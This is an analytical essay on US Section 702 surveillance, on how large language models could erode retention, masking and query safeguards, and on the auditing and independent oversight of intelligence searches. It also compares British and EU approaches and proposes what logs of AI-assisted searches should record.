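The United States has no general rule of purpose limitation for its intelligence agencies. The closest counterpart is the set of rules attached to Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' communications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the procedures for up to a year at a time but doesn't approve each target.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains how an NSA analyst chooses a surveillance target. She must reasonably believe the person is a foreigner outside the United States and a likely source of foreign intelligence. If she can't establish his nationality, she presumes he is not American. The government then obtains his messages from companies such as Google or from the cables that carry internet traffic. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702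 and the warrant dispute* (2026), there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

Suppose the NSA uses Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to target a man in Lahore who emails his cousin in Ohio. The agency gets the whole exchange, although it couldn't have targeted the cousin under this law. The government calls this incidental collection, and the NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' messages it obtains this way.

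Minimization is meant to protect the cousin. It consists of rules that limit how long agencies keep data about people who aren't targets, who sees them and how they are searched:

- **Retention.** Agencies generally delete unreviewed messages about Americans after five years, unless a senior official determines in writing that they serve a foreign intelligence need.
- **Masking.** Reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1." An analyst who wants the name must request it and show a need to know, and the agency records the decision.
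- **Querying.** Before searching the messages, an analyst needs a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that aren't too broad and a recorded factual justification. The FBI has extra rules for searches that use an American's name, email address or other identifier.

Much other collection has weaker protection. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, lets agencies collect communications overseas in bulk without a target or court supervision. In one such program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The minimization rules for this material resemble those for Section 702, but the executive branch writes and supervises them itself.

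### Patel's argument that LLMs weaken each rule

In July 2026, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued in Just Security that LLMs weaken all three minimization rules even if nobody breaks them.

She argues that the five-year retention limit partly depended on scarce labor. Agencies couldn't review everything, so they had to delete much of it. A model can read far more and write a foreign intelligence justification for keeping almost any message. A senior official still has to approve, but if a model produced 100,000 justifications and the official spent five minutes on each, reviewing them would take more than four years of full-time work. The official would probably start approving them in batches. Analysts might also keep more material in the hope that a model will later find a connection they missed.

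Masking fails if a model can work out who USP1 is. A report may leave out a woman's name but mention her profession, her travels and the conference where she met the target. An AI agent has already named some of the scientists in Anthropic's anonymized interviews. An intelligence model with access to the original messages could do much better. An analyst could always guess at a name, but a model can do it for every report at once, without anyone filing an unmasking request.

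The query rules are the easiest to avoid. The FBI's extra restrictions apply when someone enters an American's identifier, and doing so also leaves a record. But a model can search by meaning, as in Patel's example of asking who is organizing a protest. Without anyone entering her name, the model could return a woman whose own messages never contain the word "protest."

Some rules would still apply to such a search. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* describes a 2023 ruling in which the surveillance court let NSA software label and organize messages without treating this as a query. The processing counts as a query once the software shows messages to a person or acts on them itself, for example by adding someone to a no-fly list. The analyst in Patel's example would therefore still need a foreign intelligence purpose and a recorded justification, but the woman would lose the extra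 protection that depends on someone naming her.

*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* draws a more reassuring conclusion from that ruling and a similar 2024 ruling on a CIA tool. It argues that a human analyst must start each search, because a query needs a factual justification before anyone sees the data and current AI systems probably can't supply one. It also argues that information inside the system harms nobody until it becomes observable outside. This view is close to judging a system by the conclusions that reach someone who can act on them, and it rightly puts the legal check before anyone sees the data.

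Having a human start the search is a weak safeguard if one question can set off hundreds of others. An analyst might justify a question about foreign funding of protests, and an AI agent might then generate its own searches about everyone who organized a protest. The surveillance court treats everything from the search terms to the retrieved messages as a single action, so an agency could argue that the analyst's justification covers all of the agent's searches.

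Patel doesn't document an agency doing any of this, and much of the evidence would be classified. Software could also help enforce the rules, for instance by finding Americans' irrelevant messages and deleting them sooner. The surveillance court thought automated processing might increase privacy, but that depends on what an agency sets the software to look for.

### The case for the existing rules

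Supporters of Section 702 argue that a query only examines messages the government has already collected lawfully. Four federal appeals courts have found incidental collection reasonable. The surveillance court held in 2024 that searching the collected messages for an American isn't a separate search under the Fourth Amendment. It reasoned that targeting limits the database mostly to foreign intelligence, minimization removes irrelevant information about Americans, and each query needs a proper purpose. Unlike a phone, which can reveal someone's whole life, the database contains only an American's communications with targets.

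Other judges disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes the case of a permanent resident who was arrested in 2011 and pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government revealed only after his sentencing that some of its evidence came from Section 702. An appeals court held in 2019 that a query must be reasonable in itself. In February 2025 a trial judge became the first to rule that searching Section 702 data for an American generally requires a warrant, and found that the agents had time to get one, since they had run queries over many months. The judge still admitted the evidence because the agents had followed the rules in force in 2011.

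The German and American disagreements are both about whether lawful collection is enough to justify later analysis. If it is, better analysis never adds to the intrusion, however much it reveals. That is hard to accept when an LLM can extract information from the same messages that no analyst could have found. The surveillance court's argument about targeting is better, because targeting limits what there is to analyze. The argument has less force for bulk collection under Executive Order 12333, which starts without a target.

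Warrants also face a practical objection. ODNI says agencies often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not yet have probable cause. *Security Without a Blank Check*, from ARI, an advocacy group that supports reform, replies that the proposed Government Surveillance Reform Act would let officials check without a warrant whether a person appears in the database. They would need a warrant to read the person's messages, except in emergencies such as an imminent threat to life. This answers much of the objection, though knowing that someone appears in the database may not be enough to obtain a warrant.

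Supporters also say that the reforms Congress passed in 2024, after repeated FBI violations, have worked. Those reforms wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The law may not explain all of the 94% drop from 2022 to 2025, because the FBI had also been changing its own systems. The figures count searches that used Americans' identifiers. If analysts instead asked a model about protests or political donations, the official count could fall while officials read more Americans' messages.

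### After the lapse

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after Congress failed to agree on reforms and a dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies cost the law Democratic support. Collection didn't stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals remain valid until they expire, and that companies must still comply with orders issued under them. The surveillance court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

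If Congress does nothing before then, the government will generally need an order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. That would be much stricter than the present rule, and many of the roughly 350,000 targets might not meet it. But some surveillance could move to less supervised programs. Six days before the law expired, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

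Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees pushed in November to restore the law before the new Congress. One plan was to attach it to the annual defense bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expected the incoming Democratic majority to demand more reform. As of November 18, lawmakers hadn't settled whether the bill would include the extension. Even a warrant requirement for Americans' messages would leave the man in Lahore as exposed as before.

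The administration has meanwhile removed the rules that dealt specifically with AI. President Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some national security uses of AI and set out steps to protect people's rights, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. President Trump rescinded both on June 5, 2026. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), bars "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" with AI, which adds little protection where the law permits the surveillance. It contains no instructions on retention, masking or queries.

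The new memorandum ordered officials to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3. There was no public sign of that policy by early December. The government may have issued it privately, since the memorandum doesn't require publication and calls for a classified annex. Either way, people outside the government can't tell whether the policy addresses the problems Patel describes.

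### Building the limits into software

Agencies could enforce some of these limits technically, so that the limits depend less on how an analyst interprets a purpose. The simplest method is to keep data in separate databases, as the Defense Intelligence Agency says it does with Americans' location records. A model can't use records it has no access to, however someone words the question. But the model will also miss some real connections, which is why agencies buy tools that merge databases. Separation also works only while nobody copies the data, which can be hard to guarantee, as ICE's trouble finding every version of the Medicaid file shows.

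A more flexible method is to tie access to purpose. Each record carries a label stating how the agency obtained it and what officials may use it for, and the software checks the label before giving the record to a model. An analyst working on foreign hackers would get different records than an analyst vetting visa applicants. But the model's answers need labels too. If an answer draws on fifty records, the safe rule is to give it the strictest restriction on any of them. Many useful answers would soon be off limits to most analysts, and managers would face pressure to loosen the labels. The software also can't verify that an analyst has stated her purpose honestly.

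Restricting analysts' questions by forbidding topics is the weakest approach, because an analyst who can't ask who is organizing a protest can ask who has been arranging buses and printing signs. Checking the answer before anyone reads it would be better. The system could withhold the name of any American the analyst didn't already have permission to search for, and require approval to reveal it. That would restore much of the protection masking was supposed to provide. It would still miss people the system failed to recognize as American, and that gap would be large if the system presumed unknown people were foreign.

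Agencies would have to build these controls themselves or order them from suppliers. A supplier probably couldn't impose them against an agency's wishes, because the White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable a system they depend on.

Patel wants Congress to make agencies show that retention, masking and query rules still work when they use these models. Agencies could test masking without exposing anyone by planting messages from invented Americans in a copy of the database, masking the names in reports, and counting how many names the model recovers. They could test the query rules by asking the model about protests or religion and counting how many invented people it returns whom nobody had named.

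## Audits, logs and independent oversight

Rules about data protect people only if somebody finds out when officials break them. The people in the database usually can't find out themselves. An innocent woman gets no notice that an analyst has read her messages, so she depends on someone else to check the analyst's work. Defenders of surveillance often cite audits as the reason she can trust whoever holds her data.

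### How an audit works

An audit begins with an audit log, a record of who searched a system, for what, when and with what stated reason. Reviewers sample these searches and check the reasons, for example by finding out whether a case number belongs to a real investigation that involves the person searched for. If an officer had no good reason for a search, someone with authority over her has to penalize her. The agency then publishes the results so that outsiders can judge how well the system works. If any of these steps is missing, the others may achieve little. For example, a log doesn't deter misuse if nobody reads it, and reviewers can't question a search that the log leaves out.

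A fairly small sample can reveal a problem. Suppose 0.5% of an agency's searches are abusive and reviewers can recognize every abuse from the log. The chance that a random sample of n searches contains at least one abuse is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

If 0.5% of searches are abusive, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one abusive search, whether the agency ran 100,000 searches or 100 million. But suppose officers give vague reasons such as "investigation" for nine in ten of the abusive searches, and reviewers let those pass. Reviewers could then recognize only 0.05% of all searches as abuses, and a sample of 600 would probably include none of those.

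| What the log reveals | Chance of finding an abuse in 600 searches | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every abuse | 95% | About 600 |
| One abuse in ten | 26% | About 6,000 |
| No abuses, because the tool officers use isn't logged | 0% | No sample is large enough |

When officers enter vague reasons for their searches, reviewers can't tell from the log alone how many of those searches were abuses. They could estimate the number by having trusted officers run 100 unjustified searches for invented people. If reviewers catch only ten of these, they are probably missing most real abuses too.

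Random samples are also bad at catching particular abusers. The Georgia police chief looked up two cars about 600 times. If reviewers had sampled 600 of every million searches, they would have had only a 30% chance of checking even one of his. Software that flags repeated searches for the same car would have found him quickly. But it finds only the patterns somebody thought to look for, so an agency needs random samples as well.

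### The FBI's searches for Americans

The best-documented test of auditing concerns the FBI's searches for Americans in messages that the government collected under Section 702. The fullest account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Around 2016, Justice Department reviewers noticed a sharp rise in improper searches. Some FBI staff had fundamentally misunderstood the rules, and a single batch search, which runs many names at once, could produce a large number of violations. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI also kept inadequate records of which searches concerned Americans.

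The violations continued for years after that ruling. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* reports more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), FBI staff improperly searched for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Few of these people could have known that a foreign intelligence database posed any risk to them.

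The auditors and the FBI disagreed about the rules, which was one reason for the delay. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's finding that lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department often disagreed over basic definitions and that poor communication between them delayed reports of violations to the court.

The FBI also built its audit system gradually. It began requiring written reasons for searches about Americans in 2019, and the attorney general ordered it to create an internal audit office in 2020. In 2021 and 2022, it required approval before certain sensitive searches and changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. It did not adopt escalating penalties for repeated negligent violations until 2023. Since 2024, a supervisor or lawyer has had to approve every search about an American, and the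 Justice Department has had to audit every one within 180 days, rather than only a sample.

The inspector general found that the widespread violations appeared to have stopped. Most of the remaining ones were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. But the review covered only a year and relied on the Justice Department's judgments about which searches were improper, and the inspector general could not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past." The FBI's audit office had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and lose its senior leadership post. The head of the office resigned the next month.

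Auditing may also make agents too cautious. Several FBI and Justice Department officials told the inspector general that agents might now be avoiding searches they ought to run and could miss a threat. This possible chilling effect on agents deserves the same scrutiny as surveillance's chilling effect on the public. The evidence so far is anecdotal, and the review didn't investigate why searches had declined.

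Other FBI work, such as assessments, gets much less scrutiny. Agents can open an assessment, which is an early inquiry, before they have facts that justify suspicion. GAO (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that the FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules for assessments, although the FBI thinks this probably misses some. The Justice Department checks a sample of national security assessments at each field office only about every four years.

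### What the falling numbers count

The FBI's reported searches for Americans have fallen sharply since 2021. The government has published two kinds of count, one of all searches and one that counts each search term only once.

| Year | All searches | Each term counted once | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Just under 3 million | |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 | Agents must opt in to Section 702 data |
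| 2023 | | 57,094 | Further internal rules |
| 2024 | | 5,518 | New law requires approval and audits |
| 2025 | | 7,413 | |

The 94% fall from 2021 to 2022 doesn't show that agents became that much more careful. The older software searched Section 702 data unless agents opted out, and the government said that about 1.9 million of the search terms in 2021 concerned potential victims of foreign hackers. Still, making agents choose to search this data improved privacy, because they are less likely to search Americans' messages when they don't need them.

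The 90% fall from 2023 to 2024 is harder to explain. Goitein (2026), in Senate testimony for the Brennan Center, argues that the 2024 law can't account for most of it, because many of its reforms only wrote existing FBI practice into law. She points to a tool whose use the FBI didn't count. If an agent opened the messages of the man in Lahore, a menu listed everyone he had written to, and the agent could select his cousin in Ohio and read their exchange. The FBI didn't consider this a search for the cousin, so it kept no count, and agents apparently didn't need approval or a written reason.

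Justice Department reviewers learned of the tool around August 2024 and decided that using it did amount to a search. By then they had no ready access to records of its past use. In CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), former NSA general counsel Glenn Gerstell says that most of these searches would probably have complied with the rules anyway, since agents were narrowing the results of a search that already complied. He concedes that nobody has the data to check this.

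Gerstell's defense is reasonable if the agent already had a good reason to look for the cousin. But a good reason to read about the man in Lahore isn't necessarily a good reason to single out one of the Americans who wrote to him, and the rules exist to make an agent justify that choice. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog more sympathetic to the program, reports that the FBI now records each use of the tool as several separate searches.

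Other official figures need similar care. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) explains that when the NSA approves an American's email address as a term for searching the content of messages, it counts the address once, however often analysts search for it. The combined count for the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center more than doubled from 3,755 in 2023 to 7,845 in 2024, while the FBI's fell.

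Searches can also move into a category with looser rules. The 2024 law generally barred the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely to find evidence of a crime, but made an exception for evidence that prosecutors must give to defendants. The American Prospect (2026) reports that searches for evidence helpful to defendants rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,083 in 2025. Goitein suspects that agents are misusing the label, though they may have become more diligent. An auditor could find out by checking whether each search matches a real prosecution.

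### A ruling the public can't read

On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved the Section 702 program for another year but objected to filtering tools that agencies use to pick out Americans' messages. The ruling is secret, and the public knows about it mostly through *The New York Times*, which obtained talking points that the administration had sent to Congress. According to The American Prospect's summary, the court ordered the agencies to rebuild the tools to follow the rules for searches about Americans. The Brennan Center says that the FBI reportedly used another filtering tool after shutting down the first, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. If so, the official counts for 2025 are incomplete too.

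The administration is appealing parts of the ruling. It may have a good argument that filtering results isn't a new search, but outsiders can't judge it without reading the court's opinion. In a letter to other senators, Wyden (2026), a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote that the opinion describes serious abuses affecting Americans' rights. The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman had asked the administration to release the opinion by May 15, but it refused.

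The 2024 law also set a 180-day deadline for reviewing important rulings for release, and that deadline passed on September 13. VPNLab.io's *Senators* (2026), which relays reporting by *WIRED*, says that Attorney General Todd Blanche answered "Yes" in July when asked whether he would meet it. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the government is breaking the law. EPIC sued for the opinion on November 24.

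The FBI's record is good evidence that auditing can change what officials do. But the large fall in searches came six years after reviewers first noticed the problem, and some of the later fall may reflect what the FBI chose to count as a search. Auditors found the first filtering tool even though its searches weren't in the log, but they could no longer find out whom agents had used it to look for.

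### Reviewers outside the agency

The FBI is part of the Justice Department, which audits it, so outside reviewers matter. The main independent reviewer of American counterterrorism programs is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found little value in the NSA's bulk phone records. In January 2025 President Trump fired the board's Democratic members, leaving it with one member when it needs three for a quorum. Two of them sued. In November, while their case was before an appeals court, James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the judges should rule for them.

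The board's staff have continued to work, and Gerstell cites their report on Section 702 as evidence that the reforms succeeded. Staff can gather facts without a full board. But an agency is easier to ignore when it has no quorum, and its staff have reason to be cautious if the president can fire board members for their conclusions.

Independent oversight is only one of the safeguards that European human rights law requires for bulk interception. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk, but required "end-to-end safeguards." An independent body must approve the operation at the start, officials must assess at each stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, and the operation must be subject to independent supervision and review afterward.

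Britain lost because it lacked some of the earlier safeguards. A government minister had approved the warrants, the applications didn't describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and analysts didn't need prior internal approval for terms linked to a particular person. The court thought well of the watchdog and the tribunal that reviewed the system afterward, but their review couldn't make up for the missing safeguards.

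Britain had already replaced that system. Under a 2016 law, a judge must approve a minister's decision to issue a warrant. The judge belongs to the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, which also inspects the agencies and publishes annual reports. The commissioner must tell people when an agency's error has caused them significant harm, if he considers telling them to be in the public interest. People who suspect surveillance can complain to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened. Many American plaintiffs have lost their cases because they lacked that proof.

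Even this design depends on agencies telling the truth. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, had held people's data unlawfully for years. MI5 had known of serious problems with how it stored and deleted data but did not tell the commissioner until 2019. Judges had been approving its warrants on the understanding that it followed the rules.

### Approval before the first search

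About two dozen American cities and counties require elected officials to approve surveillance tools. Before the police can buy or use one, they typically have to publish a report on its likely effects and a policy for its use, and the council votes in public. The police then report each year on how they used it. These ordinances let residents decide whether the police should have a tool, a question that audits of individual searches don't cover. But councils seldom see the searches themselves. A software update can also let license plate cameras search for people by description, such as a man in a cowboy hat, so an ordinance needs to treat such an update as a new tool.

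Police can also get around a reporting rule. A 2022 ordinance in New Orleans allowed facial recognition only in searches for particular suspects in violent crimes and required police to report to the city council. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that for about two years officers had received automatic alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned faces on the street. The resulting arrests didn't appear in the reports to the council.

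The EU's AI Act will require logs from most of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many that police use. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the software searched, which images or other inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. Organizations that use high-risk systems must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is short given that the US Justice Department has 180 days just to review an FBI search. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must also assess how it could affect people's rights and send the results to a regulator.

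These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. After the European Commission proposed a delay, the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed December 2, 2027, as the new date for systems of this kind. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already use comply.

The public will learn less about police systems than about other public systems. Most public bodies must list their high-risk systems in a public database, with a summary of the rights assessment. Police and immigration authorities don't have to include the summary, and they register their systems in a closed section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can read. Secrecy is reasonable for a current investigation, but harder to justify for a general assessment of whether a system treats people fairly.

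### What a log of AI searches should record

Intelligence agencies disclose very little about how they use AI. In November 2026 Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* investigated their use of it through leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements, with a focus on Britain. The campaign group concluded that agencies appear to use AI to analyze sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It also found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules. These findings are good evidence of secrecy but can't show how often agencies misuse the tools. The group's conclusion that British agencies use AI with "few guardrails" is too broad, since they still need warrants for much of their data and the commissioner inspects them. But those checks may miss a great deal if the agencies' records don't show what the AI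 did.

FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the FBI doubled its AI applications in 2025. The Justice Department's inventory has 315 AI entries, but the department says the list is incomplete because the law restricts what it can share. Wyden (2026) warned the Senate in April that the government could use AI to process huge amounts of data and identify Americans for warrantless searches.

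Suppose an analyst asks an LLM who has been organizing protests with foreign money. The model reads 40,000 messages and returns 212 names, 180 of which appear to belong to Americans. An auditor would learn little about this search from an ordinary log.

| What to record | In a log of typed search terms | In a log designed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No American's name or number | The full question, the conversation before it, and any searches the AI ran on its own |
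| Data reached | The name of the database | All 40,000 messages, including those the answer doesn't mention |
| People surfaced | Nobody | All 212 people, with 180 marked as presumed Americans |
| Model version | Nothing | The exact model, its settings and its standing instructions |

If official statistics counted the people who appear in search results instead of the names typed, this search would add 180 to the total. That count would also be harder to reduce by redefining "search", because it depends on what the analyst learned rather than which menu or text box she used.

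The log should record the model version, because an update can change whom the system names. If auditors find that a version keeps linking one religious group to terrorism, they need to know which earlier answers came from that version. The log should also keep the answer itself, because rerunning the question may not reproduce it.

A log of officials' searches would itself be dangerous, because it would list everyone they had looked into, including people they quickly cleared. An agency could replace the names with codes and let an outside inspector hold the key. The agency must also be unable to edit or delete the log unnoticed, or an official could erase the evidence of a search.

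Reviewers couldn't read the stated reason for every search by hand. Another AI system could compare each one with the case file, which would remove the need for sampling. But if it shares the first model's blind spots, it may approve the same mistakes. Inspectors could measure how often this happens with the same planted searches that test human reviewers.

### Auditing what should be banned

Some opponents of mass surveillance think audits make it worse. Auditors check whether officials followed the rules, not whether the rules are acceptable, so a good result can make an unacceptable program look respectable. This objection has some merit. In March 2026 fact sheets, intelligence agencies claimed that 98.9% of the FBI's searches for Americans complied with the rules, according to VPNLab.io, and didn't mention the court's findings about filtering tools. In Xinjiang, close monitoring of the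 police helped to make repression more thorough.

But much of the best evidence against these programs comes from logs and the people who reviewed them. Without them, the public might never have heard about the 19,000 donors or the Texas search for a woman who had an abortion. Bans need auditing too. From 2018 to 2024, the law required the FBI to get a court order before reading Section 702 data about Americans in certain criminal investigations, but Goitein says the FBI never complied.

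Auditing is enough for searches that are acceptable when the official gives an honest reason and the log records everything, such as looking up a kidnapper's car. It is not enough for searches that would be wrong even then, such as asking a model to list a city's gay teachers or everyone who attended a peaceful protest. A legislature should ban searches of that kind, and the log would then provide evidence of any violation.
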